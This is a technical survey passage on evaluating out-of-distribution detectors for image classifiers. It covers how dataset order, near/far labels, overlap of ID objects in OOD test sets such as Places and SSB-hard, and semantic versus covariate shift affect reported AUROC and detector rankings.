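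The effect depends on the order of the pair, as a small example shows. Suppose an image consists of independent pixels with a mean of 0. In one dataset the pixels have a standard deviation of 1, and in the other, smoother one they have a standard deviation of 0.5. A model fits whichever dataset it was trained on perfectly. The expected log-likelihoods per pixel are:

| Model trained on | High-contrast images | Smooth images |
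|---|---|---|
| High-contrast images | −1.42 | −1.04 |
| Smooth images | −2.23 | −0.73 |

The model trained on high-contrast images assigns a higher likelihood to the smooth ones, because their pixels stay close to the mean, where the density is highest. The model trained on smooth images also assigns them a much higher likelihood than it assigns to high-contrast images. With only ten pixels per image, the negative log-likelihood has an AUROC of 0.02 for the first model and 0.98 for the second.

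Both models rank the images in the same order, by the sum of their squared pixel values. This sum is an equally strong cue in either direction, but the score treats only one end of the scale as OOD. Song and colleagues attributed the reversal to models that fit their data badly. These two models fit perfectly, so a bad fit can't be the only cause.

Measurements on real images mostly agree about the direction. Javid and colleagues trained separate models on CIFAR-10 and SVHN and tested thirteen detectors on the pair both ways. Twelve of them did better with SVHN as the ID dataset. Some examples:

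| Detector | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | SVHN against CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Typicality test | 0.714 | 0.957 |
| WAIC | 0.760 | 0.978 |
| Likelihood of a diffusion model | 0.545 | 0.635 |
| LMD | 0.821 | 0.780 |
| DUO | 0.986 | 0.995 |

WAIC combines the likelihoods of several generative models. LMD, the exception, hides part of an image, lets a diffusion model fill it in, and compares the result with the original. DUO is their own method. (The name is easily confused with DUQ, which has nothing to do with diffusion.)

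Swapping the two datasets can lower the score far more than this. DiffPath, a detector that measures how an image changes along a diffusion model's path between image and noise, scored 0.964 with CelebA's portraits as the ID data and SVHN as the OOD data, but 0.328 with the two exchanged. Reporting only one of these results would make the detector look either nearly perfect or worse than chance.

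A classifier's results can also depend on which dataset of the pair it was trained on. Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on FashionMNIST and reported an AUROC of 0.843 on MNIST. Abdelzad and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.981 on FashionMNIST for a classifier trained on MNIST. The two groups used different networks, so the order of the pair may not explain the whole gap.

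### The same pair under different detectors

When van Amersfoort and colleagues called FashionMNIST against MNIST difficult, they cited Nalisnick and colleagues. The reputation thus came from the likelihoods of generative models, whereas DUQ is a classifier. Van Amersfoort and colleagues also tested their FashionMNIST model on NotMNIST, which they considered the easy partner for MNIST. The table shows AUROCs averaged over five runs, for several weights of the penalty that keeps the network sensitive to changes in the image:

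| Penalty weight | NotMNIST | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.933 | 0.948 |
| 0.05 | 0.946 | 0.955 |
| 0.2 | 0.945 | 0.944 |
| 0.5 | 0.946 | 0.932 |
| 1.0 | 0.945 | 0.934 |

At the chosen weight of 0.05, the supposedly easy letters are no easier to detect than the digits. The difference of 0.009 is too small to call the letters harder, since the NotMNIST results had a standard deviation of 0.018 across runs. With a weight of 0.5 or 1.0, the letters are slightly easier to detect. Which of two OOD datasets is easier can therefore depend on a training setting, even for one kind of model and one ID dataset.

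Changing the score can matter more than changing the dataset. On FashionMNIST against MNIST, RealNVP's plain likelihood had an AUROC of 0.10, but van Amersfoort and colleagues quote 0.994 for another likelihood-based method, which tries to separate the likelihood of the object from that of the background. Although that method used a different generative model, the result still shows that the difficulty of this pair depends on the detection method as well as the datasets.

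The ranking of methods also changes with the dataset pair. DUQ clearly beat an ensemble of five classifiers on FashionMNIST against MNIST (0.955 to 0.861), but the ensemble was slightly ahead on CIFAR-10 against SVHN (0.933 to 0.927).

Datasets that look very easy to a person can be the hardest for a particular score. Abdelzad and colleagues trained a VGG-16 classifier on CIFAR-100 and tested it on images of uniform random noise. Using the highest class probability as the detection score gave an AUROC of 0.081, so the classifier was usually more confident about the noise than about real photographs. Their early-layer detector had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same images.

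### Near-OOD and far-OOD

Benchmarks try to control the difficulty by sorting the OOD datasets. Yang and colleagues use two kinds of change for this. A semantic shift is a change in which classes appear, and a covariate shift is a change in how the images look. In OpenOOD, a near-OOD dataset has only a semantic shift relative to the ID data, while a far-OOD dataset also has an obvious covariate shift. These are the sets for two of its benchmarks, after the removal of images whose classes overlap with CIFAR-10:

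| ID data | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet | MNIST, FashionMNIST, Texture, Places365 |
| MNIST | NotMNIST, FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet, Texture, Places365 |

FashionMNIST is far from CIFAR-10 and near to MNIST, so the labels describe pairs of datasets. That is sensible, but the labels in the MNIST row are questionable. Yang and colleagues count NotMNIST and FashionMNIST as near because their background style is similar to MNIST's. But van Amersfoort and colleagues considered NotMNIST a much simpler partner for MNIST, and using the highest class probability as the detection score already gave 0.981 on MNIST against FashionMNIST. The same score gave no more than 0.93 on any of the photograph sets that Abdelzad and colleagues tested against CIFAR-10.

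Benchmark builders call a pair of datasets "near" when they consider the two similar, but the pair may still be easy to tell apart and may still differ in low-level cues. Clothing and digits both appear on black, but the digit images are darker on average, and a detector could use that. TinyImageNet counts as near to CIFAR-10, and the early-layer detector still reached 0.959 and 0.983 on it.

A stricter way to remove such cues is to split a single dataset by class, so that all the images have the same source, size and processing. OpenOOD includes such benchmarks from open-set recognition, a closely related field. One uses six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes for training and treats the other four as unknown, and the MNIST version averages over five such splits. Some cues can remain, since ship images tend to contain more blue than horse images. The resulting model also differs from the ten-class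 model that most papers report on.

### Measuring closeness

Winkens and colleagues proposed a numerical measure in 2020, the confusion log probability. *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection* (2022) uses a version with one value for each ID class. It starts from an ensemble of N classifiers and asks how readily they mistake OOD images for members of an ID class k:

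c_k(x) = (1/N) · Σⱼ pⱼ(k | x)

CLP_k = log[(1/|D|) · Σ c_k(x)]

Here pⱼ(k | x) is the probability that classifier j assigns to class k for the image x. The second sum is over all images in the OOD test set D, and |D| is the number of images in D.

For example, if three classifiers give a photograph of a bus probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 of being a lorry, then c_k is 0.2 for that photograph. An average c_k of 0.02 over the whole OOD set gives a confusion log probability of −3.9 for lorries, and an average of 0.0001 gives −9.2. Values closer to zero mean that the datasets are easier to confuse. Summing c_k over all ID classes before averaging gives one figure for the pair.

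That figure is informative only if the classifiers are also trained on the OOD classes. A classifier trained only on the ID classes assigns them a total probability of 1, so the figure would be log 1 = 0 for every OOD dataset. Training on OOD data is acceptable here because the measure describes the test and the detector does not use it.

The measure also depends on which dataset is used as the ID dataset. Suppose the classifiers on average assign 10% of their probability for images from dataset B to classes of dataset A, but only 1% of their probability for A's images to B's classes. The value is −2.3 with A as the ID dataset and −4.6 with B as the ID dataset, so B's images are harder to recognise as OOD than A's.

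The measure has two weaknesses. Its value depends on which classifiers are used, and a low value doesn't show why the datasets were easy to tell apart. If every OOD image has a slight green tint, the classifiers will probably learn the tint, and the value will be low, indicating a distant pair, even if the objects are almost the same.

### Near-OOD images made to order

Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, objected that the usual dataset pairs were arbitrary and that "near" and "far" had no proper definition. They listed MNIST against FashionMNIST as a saturated benchmark, the same year OpenOOD classed it as near-OOD. Instead of using existing datasets, they trained a generative network to produce near-OOD images for a given ID dataset.

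The generated images should look like ID images. Mukhoti and colleagues measured this with LPIPS, which compares the activations that two images produce in a pretrained network and agrees fairly well with human judgements of similarity. The images should also not belong to any ID class. As a stand-in for this, they used the disagreement within an ensemble of T classifiers:

MI(x) = H[average of the T predictions] − average of the T values of H[prediction],

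where H is the entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. If one classifier is certain that an image shows a cat and another is certain that it shows a dog, the average prediction is half cat and half dog, with an entropy of 0.69. Each separate prediction has an entropy of 0, so MI is 0.69. If both classifiers say "half cat, half dog", both terms are 0.69 and MI is 0. The measure therefore picks out images on which the classifiers contradict each other, and leaves out those they all find ambiguous.

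Ensembles and vision transformers, which were among the best detectors at the time, consistently did worse on the generated images than on the standard datasets. This held for MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Models that did better on the generated images also tended to do better on the standard datasets. Mukhoti and colleagues take this as a sign that reliable evaluation may not need a separate OOD dataset.

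The drop for ensembles is more striking than it might seem, because the generator was rewarded for images that make an ensemble disagree, and an ensemble can use disagreement as its OOD score. It's less clear that the images represent unfamiliar objects. A badly drawn dog could also make classifiers disagree, and a detector that accepts it as a dog has arguably made no mistake. The agreement in ranking is useful, but it doesn't show that either kind of test predicts performance on the new objects a deployed system will meet.

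### How large the gap is now

Results from 2021 suggested that the gap between near- and far-OOD detection might close. According to Mukhoti and colleagues, a vision transformer tested by Fort and colleagues reached an AUROC of around 0.96 on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 and over 0.995 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. The transformer had been pretrained on other images and then fine-tuned on the ID dataset. Pretraining can expose a model to the same kinds of object that the test counts as OOD, so the CIFAR-100 result is not directly comparable with that of a model trained on CIFAR-100 alone.

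Detectors without that help still perform poorly. In 2026, Javid and colleagues reported results for diffusion models trained only on unlabelled ID images, covering both orders of the CIFAR pair and ten other pairs that combine the CIFAR datasets, SVHN and CelebA. The last column below is the average over those ten. DDPM-OOD adds noise to an image, removes it with the diffusion model, and scores the difference from the original. EigenScore estimates how uncertain the model is about the clean image.

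| Detector | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | Average of the other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.558 | 0.480 | 0.60 |
| DiffPath | 0.554 | 0.475 | 0.84 |
| DDPM-OOD | 0.618 | 0.462 | 0.87 |
| EigenScore | 0.880 | 0.642 | 0.85 |
| DUO | 0.876 | 0.657 | 0.92 |

DDPM-OOD looks like a strong detector in the last column but is slightly worse than chance in the column before it. Eight of the thirteen detectors compared scored below 0.5 on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10. The best result on that pair, DUO's 0.657, is still poor. The reversed order may be harder because CIFAR-100 is much more varied, so a new photograph of an animal or a vehicle falls more easily within its range.

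DUO's lead over EigenScore also comes almost entirely from the other ten pairs, because the detectors are practically equal on the two CIFAR pairs. DUO did lead on a separate near-OOD benchmark that adds TinyImageNet, averaging 0.835 to EigenScore's 0.794. DUO averaged 0.999 with portraits as the ID data and animal faces and microscope images as the OOD data.

The far pairs aren't all easy for DUO, though. It scored only 0.544 on CIFAR-100 against CelebA, lower than on either CIFAR pair, while the much weaker DiffPath scored 0.887. CIFAR-100 has some classes of people, so CelebA's portraits may be less foreign to it than their different style suggests. With CelebA as the ID dataset and CIFAR-100 as the OOD dataset, both detectors scored 1.000.

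When trained on ImageNet-1K, the patch-based detector in *DisCoPatch* did almost as well on near-OOD data as on far-OOD data, though its near-OOD result could partly reflect differences in texture or processing as well as unfamiliar objects.

### Why reconstruction fails on easy-looking images

DDPM-OOD relies on the idea that a diffusion model should restore familiar images better than unfamiliar ones. Javid and colleagues show why this can go wrong. For the best possible denoiser, the average error on OOD images minus the average error on ID images is the sum of two terms:

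- The difference in how hard the two kinds of image are to denoise, if each had a denoiser made for it. This can be positive or negative.
- The extra error on OOD images from using the ID denoiser on them. This is never negative.

The smooth and high-contrast pixels from the likelihood example illustrate this. Suppose we add noise with a variance of 1 to each pixel. If the high-contrast images are ID, the best denoiser for them halves every noisy value, and its average squared error is 0.50. On the smooth images, this denoiser has an error of 0.31, while one made for them would have an error of 0.20. The first term is therefore −0.30 and the second is about 0.11, so the OOD images have a lower error than the ID images by 0.19 and the detector fails. If the smooth images are ID instead, the errors are 0.20 for ID images and 0.68 for OOD images, and the detector works. Reconstruction error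 thus has the same weakness for simple images as the likelihood, and its success also depends on which dataset is ID.

DUO also measures sensitivity by shifting the noisy image slightly in many random directions and recording how strongly the activations in an intermediate layer respond. Suppose the ID values are always −1 or 1 and the OOD value is 0. Heavy noise makes the two ID values hard to distinguish, so the denoiser predicts something near 0, and the OOD value has the smaller error. But the prediction is also most sensitive around 0, because a small change in the input makes one ID value more plausible than the other. Sensitivity can therefore help detect the OOD value even when its error is small.

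This wouldn't help in the example with smooth pixels, where the best denoiser responds equally to a small change at every value. Real networks are more complicated than either example, and DUO's near-perfect AUROCs on SVHN show that the combination often works on simple images.

Javid and colleagues chose all of DUO's settings without OOD data. They selected the layer, for instance, by testing how well its sensitivity separated ID images from rotated and flipped copies. This avoids the problem with Abdelzad and colleagues' layer selection.

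### A theoretical reason for the gap

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines when OOD detection can be learned. It defines OOD detection as learnable for a family of OOD distributions if some algorithm, trained only on ID data, approaches the best achievable result as the amount of training data grows, whichever distribution in the family appears at test time.

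They define OOD data as far-OOD if every possible OOD input is more than some fixed distance from every possible ID input. Detection is then learnable under suitable conditions on the model and the data. The intuition is simple for a detector that measures the distance to the nearest training example. With enough training data, every typical ID input is close to some example, while every OOD input is still more than the fixed distance from all of them.

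Near-OOD data may overlap with the ID data, so the same input could come from either source. Suppose only two images are possible, A and B, and each makes up half of the ID data. The OOD data are either always A or always B, and we can't tell which from the training data.

If the detector gives A the higher OOD score and the OOD data are always A, the AUROC is 0.75, because half the ID images are B and score lower, while the other half are A and tie. This is the best possible result. If the OOD data are always B, the same detector gets 0.25. Giving both images the same score gives 0.5 in either case. No rule gets 0.75 in both cases, and more ID data wouldn't help, since the missing information is whether the OOD data are A or B.

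Fang and colleagues say only that some near-OOD tasks may involve such an overlap. They don't show that CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 overlap this way, and they describe the theory of near-OOD detection as an open question. Removing the overlap isn't always enough, because some of their impossibility results apply even when no input can come from both distributions.

Their gap is also a distance between inputs and doesn't measure what the inputs depict. White digits on black and the same digits in black on white are very far apart in pixel values, so by this definition an inverted copy of MNIST would be far-OOD for MNIST, although every image still shows a familiar digit.

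## Errors that come with harder pairs

Replacing an easy dataset pair with a closer one makes shared classes more likely. If zebras are a training class and the OOD set contains photographs of zebras, a good detector will accept them, and the evaluation will count each one as a mistake. This overlap usually makes detection look worse than it is, the opposite of the usual effect of low-level cues.

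### What overlap does to the AUROC

Suppose that a share c of the OOD set is indistinguishable from ID data, and that the detector has an AUROC of A on the rest. Draw one ID input and one OOD input at random. With probability 1 − c the OOD input is genuine, and it gets the higher score with probability A. With probability c it is effectively another ID input, so it gets the higher score half the time. Together this gives

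measured AUROC = (1 − c)A + c/2.

At c = 0.3, a true AUROC of 0.95 is measured as 0.815, and at c = 0.5 even a perfect detector can't exceed 0.75. Differences in AUROC between detectors are multiplied by 1 − c, so at c = 0.5, AUROCs of 0.95 and 0.90 become 0.725 and 0.70.

FPR95 changes in a similar way. If a share c of the OOD test set looks like ID data and the detector accepts a share F of the genuine OOD inputs, the measured FPR95 is (1 − c)F + 0.95c, because the threshold accepts 95% of inputs that look like ID data. At c = 0.5, a perfect detector (F = 0) would have a measured FPR95 of 47.5%.

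Some images in an OOD test set contain ID objects but don't look like typical ID photographs, such as a zebra half hidden behind a tree. Let c be the fraction of the OOD set made up of these overlapping images. Let A be the probability that a truly OOD image outscores a random ID image, and B the same probability for an overlapping image. The measured AUROC is (1 − c)A + cB, and B can differ between detectors. Suppose c is 0.4. A strong detector with A = 0.95 recognises the hidden zebras, so its B is 0.5 and its measured AUROC is 0.77. A weaker detector with A = 0.90 misses most of them, so its B is 0.75 and its measured AUROC is 0.84. The test therefore ranks the weaker detector higher.

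### What the ImageNet test sets contain

Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, checked the OOD sets commonly used with ImageNet-1K by searching 400 random images from each set for objects from any of the thousand ID classes. They counted an image as OOD only if it showed no such object, even in the background, and left unclear images out of the count. The last two columns below apply the formulas above to their figures, assuming that the overlapping images look just like ID data.

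| OOD set | Images with ID objects | Highest possible AUROC | Lowest possible FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 0.70 | 57% |
| Species | 57.0% | 0.72 | 54% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% | 0.73 | 51% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 0.79 | 40% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 0.87 | 24% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 0.90 | 19% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 0.98 | 5% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 0.99 | 2% |

With samples of 400, the shares are uncertain by up to about five percentage points either way. Li and colleagues state in their 2025 survey that rigorous filtering has removed all overlap from iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures. This is nearly true of iNaturalist but plainly wrong for Places and Textures.

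Some of the overlap comes from the class lists. Places has a class for hayfields and ImageNet-1K has one for hay. SSB, the Semantic Shift Benchmark, contains rainbow lorikeets although "lorikeet" is an ID class. Other images belong to a new class but also show an object from an ID class, such as an aeroplane in a picture of the sky or a plate in a picture of a table knife, so checking class names can't catch them.

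Overlap isn't confined to near-OOD sets, since the scenes in Places can also contain ID objects, but selecting for difficulty makes it worse. ImageNet-O includes only images on which a classifier was highly confident, and a classifier may be confident because it has recognised an ID object. Suppose that 5% of a pool of images contain ID objects, and that the classifier is confident on 80% of those and on 10% of the others. Confident images with ID objects then make up 4% of the pool and confident images without them make up 9.5%, so nearly 30% of the selected images contain ID objects.

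The limits in the table aren't strict. In the earlier comparison of ways to treat activations, ReAct reached 0.898 on Textures, above the supposed maximum of 0.87. Even if it ranked every clean texture perfectly, the overlapping images would have to outscore ID images about 60% of the time to produce that figure. ReAct used a ResNet-50 there, and Bitterwolf and colleagues show how such a network can score better by failing to recognise objects. One of their examples is an image of a flying fox with oranges in the background. A vision transformer recognised the oranges, which are an ID class, and accepted the image, which the test counted as an error. The ResNet-50 classified the image as a squirrel monkey, but with such low confidence that it rejected the image, which the test counted as correct.

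For smaller benchmarks, comparing class lists is enough to find a good deal of overlap. In OpenOOD, Yang and colleagues removed 1,305 images from Places365 for the CIFAR benchmarks, about 3.6% of the set. Leaving them in would have limited a perfect detector to an AUROC of about 0.98. They also removed 1,207 of TinyImageNet's 10,000 test images for CIFAR-10 and 2,502 for CIFAR-100, where the limit would otherwise have been about 0.87. But their ImageNet benchmark included Species and ImageNet-O, which they described as carefully curated to exclude ID classes.

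### A test set without ID objects

Bitterwolf and colleagues concluded that building a clean and difficult OOD set requires looking at every image, so they did. Their set, NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), has 5,879 images in 64 classes. More than half of the classes come from Species, and the rest from collections of food, household objects and scenes or from newly gathered photographs.

They first chose classes that no reasonable reading of an ImageNet label could cover. They excluded Sumatran orangutans, for example, because the ImageNet label lists "orangutan" as well as the scientific name of the Bornean species. They then inspected each image themselves and removed it if an ID object was even partly visible or if they couldn't be sure. To help them remember a thousand classes, the screen showed the five ID classes that a vision transformer ranked most likely. This might have made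 them slightly better at finding objects that such networks recognise, and removing the images that contain those objects would favour vision transformers in the test.

They also measured the effect of cleaning on the old sets, by scoring the same 400 images before and after removing those that contained ID objects. For a vision transformer on Species, removing them lowered FPR95 by 25.6 percentage points with the highest class probability as the score and by 33.2 points with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from the nearest class centre, relative to their usual spread. On Places the drops were 19.6 and 26.3 points, so the overlap had hidden part of the Mahalanobis distance's advantage. With one strong detector on Species, more than 85% of the supposed false positives contained ID objects.

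Rankings also changed on NINCO. For a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-1K was drawn, ViM had been the best score on the old sets. ViM combines the logits with the part of the features that lies outside their main directions of variation. On NINCO, the Mahalanobis distance came first for the same model, and a variant of it rose from sixth place to second. NINCO also has different classes from the old sets, so removing ID objects may not explain every change of rank. The before-and-after comparison on the same images is better evidence of that effect.

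Detectors still make errors on the clean images. The vision transformer with the Mahalanobis distance averaged an AUROC of 0.950 across the 64 classes, but it accepted as in-distribution 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which networks often confuse with sea lions, and 84% of the doughnuts, which they confuse with bagels. Labelling mistakes do not explain these errors. A classifier trained on the larger set of classes identified 92% of the fur seals correctly, so the photographs contain enough information to recognise them.

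Bitterwolf and colleagues added 17 sets of simple artificial images, such as plain black or white ones, which a broken or covered camera might produce. ViM did well on NINCO with the pretrained transformer but classified every white image as in-distribution. Testing on difficult photographs, even a clean set of them, therefore can't replace testing on very simple images.

Under their definition of OOD, a road image with an unknown obstacle doesn't count as OOD if it also contains a traffic light and "traffic light" is an ID class, even though a driving system may need to notice the obstacle. Removing such images is fair to a detector that gives each image a single score, but it excludes a situation that people often use to explain why OOD detection matters. Handling that situation requires a detector that scores parts of an image separately.

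### New classes or any change?

Even with a clean OOD set, researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag covariate shift as well as semantic shift. They agree that it should flag a photograph of an animal that isn't in any training class. The dispute is over inputs such as a blurred photograph or a pencil sketch of an animal from a training class, where only the appearance has changed.

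One reason to flag only new classes is that the sketch has a correct label. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) write in *OpenOOD v1.5* that a classifier should recognise a blurry dog as a dog, so their "full-spectrum" test adds changed images of known classes to the ID side. A detector passes only if it accepts these images and still rejects new classes. They found this very hard for all the methods they tried.

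*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives a further reason. Many users would rather have a model that works on scans from another hospital than one that only flags them as different, and designers build networks to ignore such changes. A convolutional network, for instance, should respond in much the same way when an object moves across the image. A detector that uses such a network's predictions to identify a change in appearance therefore depends on information the network is supposed to discard.

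They show that the conflict can make a classifier less accurate. Outlier exposure trains a classifier to make low-confidence predictions on a collection of outliers, which usually helps it detect new classes. In their test with CIFAR-10, it lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy on changed images of known classes by more than 10%.

The opposing argument is that a car's vision system is just as dangerous when it mislabels a pedestrian in fog as when it mislabels an unknown object. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) describes several papers, including one by Jaeger and colleagues, that count an image as ID if the model classifies it correctly and OOD if it doesn't. Researchers call this failure detection, and it flags a changed appearance only when the change leads to an error.

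A detector could go further and flag every sketch, because sketches don't come from the distribution of the training photographs. This is the most literal reading of "out-of-distribution", and it suits an operator who wants to know that a camera has dimmed before the classifier starts making errors. But it raises alarms for inputs that the classifier handles well.

Failure detection measures something users care about, but its ID and OOD labels depend on the model. The same sketch can be ID for one network and OOD for another, so the same files can form a different test for each network. New-class detection keeps the labels fixed, which makes comparisons simpler, but it counts rejecting a sketch of a known class as a false alarm even if the classifier would have mislabelled it.

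### The same sketch under three labels

A small example shows how much depends on this choice. Suppose the model knows zebras, and a detector gives these OOD scores:

- ordinary photographs of zebras: 0.1 and 0.3
- sketches of zebras that the classifier recognises: 0.2 and 0.4
- sketches of zebras that it mislabels: 0.7 and 0.9
- photographs of an unknown animal: 0.5 and 0.6

| What counts as OOD | AUROC |
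|---|---|
| Only the unknown animal | 0.67 |
| Everything the classifier gets wrong | 1.00 |
| The unknown animal and every sketch | 0.92 |

The scores are the same in every row. The mislabelled sketches are false alarms under the first label and successes under the other two.

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky made this comparison on real images. They built a dataset of new classes, ImageNet-OOD, meant to differ from ImageNet-1K in its classes but hardly at all in style. They took the images from ImageNet-21K because it was gathered in the same way as ImageNet-1K. They removed every class that includes an ID class or falls within one. They also removed all living things, because the tree of concepts behind ImageNet handles them inconsistently. For example, it doesn't place "cattle" under "herbivore".

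They also removed classes that the ID labels would cover if read more broadly. A model that separates dogs from vehicles might have learned to separate animals from vehicles, in which case a cat is arguably just an unusual example of the first group. They spent 20 hours choosing classes that people can tell apart from the ID classes and 6 hours filtering out mislabelled images, which left 31,807 images in 637 classes. If one person checked every image in those 6 hours, they spent about 0.7 seconds on each, so some images may still have ID objects in the background. Because the dataset has no living things, it can't show how well a detector recognises new species.

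They then tested nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks, with sketches of ImageNet-1K classes in place of the ordinary ID photographs. These are average AUROCs for five of them:

| Detector | All sketches ID | Mislabelled sketches OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.464 | 0.768 |
| Largest logit | 0.410 | 0.726 |
| Energy | 0.399 | 0.709 |
| ViM | 0.318 | 0.647 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.307 | 0.510 |

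When every sketch was labelled ID, the AUROC of all nine detectors fell below 0.5, meaning that they were more likely to flag a sketch of a known class than a photograph of an unknown one. Relabelling the mislabelled sketches as OOD raised the AUROC of the detector based on the highest class probability by 0.30, although neither the images nor the scores had changed.

### What detectors respond to

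The results on sketches suggest that some of the reported progress of newer detectors may come from detecting changes in image style. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky tested this with ordinary ImageNet photographs as the ID data and two OOD sets. OpenImage-O comes from another photo collection, so it may differ from the ID data in both style and classes, while ImageNet-OOD should differ mainly in classes.

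| Detector | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.846 | 0.798 |
| Largest logit | 0.879 | 0.805 |
| ViM | 0.889 | 0.798 |
| ASH-B | 0.901 | 0.795 |

ASH-B, which simplifies the activations before computing a score, beat the simplest method by 0.055 on OpenImage-O but trailed it by 0.003 on ImageNet-OOD. The best of the nine detectors on ImageNet-OOD beat the simplest method by less than 0.01.

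Even the largest logit's small lead of 0.007 there is a doubtful improvement. It ranked the new-class images almost exactly as the highest class probability did, and its lead came from accepting more of the ID photographs that the classifier had mislabelled. Failure detection counts those photographs as OOD, and on that task the largest logit scored lower than the highest class probability, at 0.841 against 0.869.

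A further check used five ResNet-50 networks with random weights. These networks haven't learned anything from any dataset, so every AUROC should be about 0.5. The AUROC was about 0.5 for ImageNet-OOD, but the detectors tended to flag blurred ImageNet photographs as OOD and accept noisy ones as in-distribution. The network's structure alone can therefore make a score respond to image quality.

Li, Lu and colleagues argue that the problem is more fundamental than the choice of datasets, because scores based on class probabilities or features don't measure whether an input comes from another distribution. Scores based on class probabilities measure how unsure the model is about which known label to give, and scores based on features measure how unusual the features are. They trained a ResNet-18 on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it with dogs. Its features for dogs overlapped heavily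 with those for cats, since it had never needed to distinguish them, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537.

They also estimated the best result any score based on a network's features could achieve by training a linear classifier on the features of both ID and OOD images, an advantage no real detector has. For ImageNet against ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC stayed below 0.95 even with features from a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data. They call the remaining error irreducible, which is a little too strong because a non-linear classifier might separate the same features better.

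Bitterwolf and colleagues found that the "striped" class in Textures often shows zebras, which ImageNet-1K includes. Li, Lu and colleagues report that scores based on class probabilities are close to chance on the striped images, and they take this as a sign that classifiers are overconfident about OOD inputs. Because of the zebras, at least some of that confidence is justified.

Their general point still holds. A classifier is not directly trained to learn what distinguishes unknown classes, so how well it detects them depends on how useful its features happen to be. A classifier trained on only three classes may miss the difference between a cat and a dog, while training on a thousand classes and pretraining can produce much richer features. Li, Lu and colleagues themselves consider broad pretraining helpful. A detector that relies on these features can still be useful, but one has to check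 this separately for each kind of input it is meant to catch.

### Test sets in use in 2026

Benchmarks have removed some contaminated sets but not all. OpenOOD v1.5 dropped Species and ImageNet-O from its ImageNet benchmark and added NINCO, but it also uses SSB-hard and Textures. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (May 2026) lists the same five OOD sets: SSB-hard, NINCO, iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O. It describes NINCO as free of contamination but SSB-hard only as near-OOD, and doesn't mention the ID objects that Bitterwolf and colleagues found in about 42% of the SSB-hard images they checked.

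The near-OOD label for SSB-hard is open to question. Zhang and colleagues found it hard to sort the ImageNet sets by meaning, so they called a set near-OOD if detectors did badly on it. But detectors can do badly just because a set overlaps with the ID data. If the overlapping images look like ID data, a perfect detector would reach only about 0.79 on SSB-hard, so the set could be labelled near-OOD even if all its genuinely new classes were easy to detect.

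## Comparing and checking reported AUROC figures

Researchers mostly report AUROC to claim that one detector is better than another, but the choice of dataset pair alone can change which detector ranks first. Van Amersfoort and colleagues compared DUQ with other methods on two pairs. The ± figures are standard deviations across runs, where the paper gives them.

| Detector | FashionMNIST against MNIST | CIFAR-10 against SVHN |
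|---|---|---|
| DUQ | 0.955 ± 0.007 | 0.927 ± 0.013 |
| DUQ without its sensitivity penalty | 0.948 ± 0.004 | 0.861 ± 0.032 |
| Ordinary classifier | 0.843 | 0.906 ± 0.007 |
| Ensemble of five classifiers | 0.861 | 0.933 ± 0.008 |
| Ensemble of five, another group's network | 0.839 | – |
| Mahalanobis distance, another group's network | 0.942 | – |
| Likelihood ratio (generative model) | 0.994 | 0.930 |

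DUQ's AUROC is 0.094 higher than the ensemble's in the first column and 0.006 lower in the second. The sensitivity penalty looks nearly useless on the clothing and digits pair, where it adds 0.007. But it adds 0.066 on CIFAR-10, where DUQ does worse than an ordinary classifier without it.

The two ensemble results in the first column show roughly how much AUROC can vary for reasons unrelated to the detector. Both groups used five classifiers on the same dataset pair, but one got 0.861 and the other 0.839. Van Amersfoort and colleagues attribute the 0.022 gap to the different network architectures. DUQ's lead over their own ensemble is more than four times as large, and the two share an architecture apart from the final layer, so the lead is probably real on this pair. DUQ's lead over the Mahalanobis distance is only 0.013, and the Mahalanobis result comes from the other group's network, so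 this lead is weak evidence that DUQ is the better detector.

The ensemble's lead of 0.006 on CIFAR-10 could easily be due to chance. If each average comes from five runs, as in the FashionMNIST experiment, the difference has a standard error of about 0.007. More test images wouldn't help much, because with 10,000 images in the smaller test set, the choice of images adds a standard error of at most 0.003, while retraining DUQ changes its AUROC by around 0.013. Someone choosing between the two might compare speed instead, since DUQ was about four times faster than the ensemble at test time.

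Evaluation errors can change AUROC by more than all but the largest of these gaps. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, using statistics from OOD batches raised the energy score's average AUROC by 0.109, about five times the gap between the two ensembles. If one group makes that mistake and another doesn't, the differences in a table that copies figures from both will mostly reflect their test scripts.

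### Ceilings and averages

On an easy dataset pair, a good detector and an excellent one get almost the same AUROC. Suppose the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 for both in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs, and the means differ by 4 for one detector and 6 for the other. Their AUROCs are 0.998 and 1.000. On a harder pair where both differences are a quarter as large, the AUROCs are 0.76 and 0.86, so the gap grows from 0.002 to 0.10.

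FashionMNIST against MNIST is already close to this point. The likelihood-ratio method reached an AUROC of 0.994, so a later detector can improve on it by at most 0.006, about a quarter of the gap between the two ensembles.

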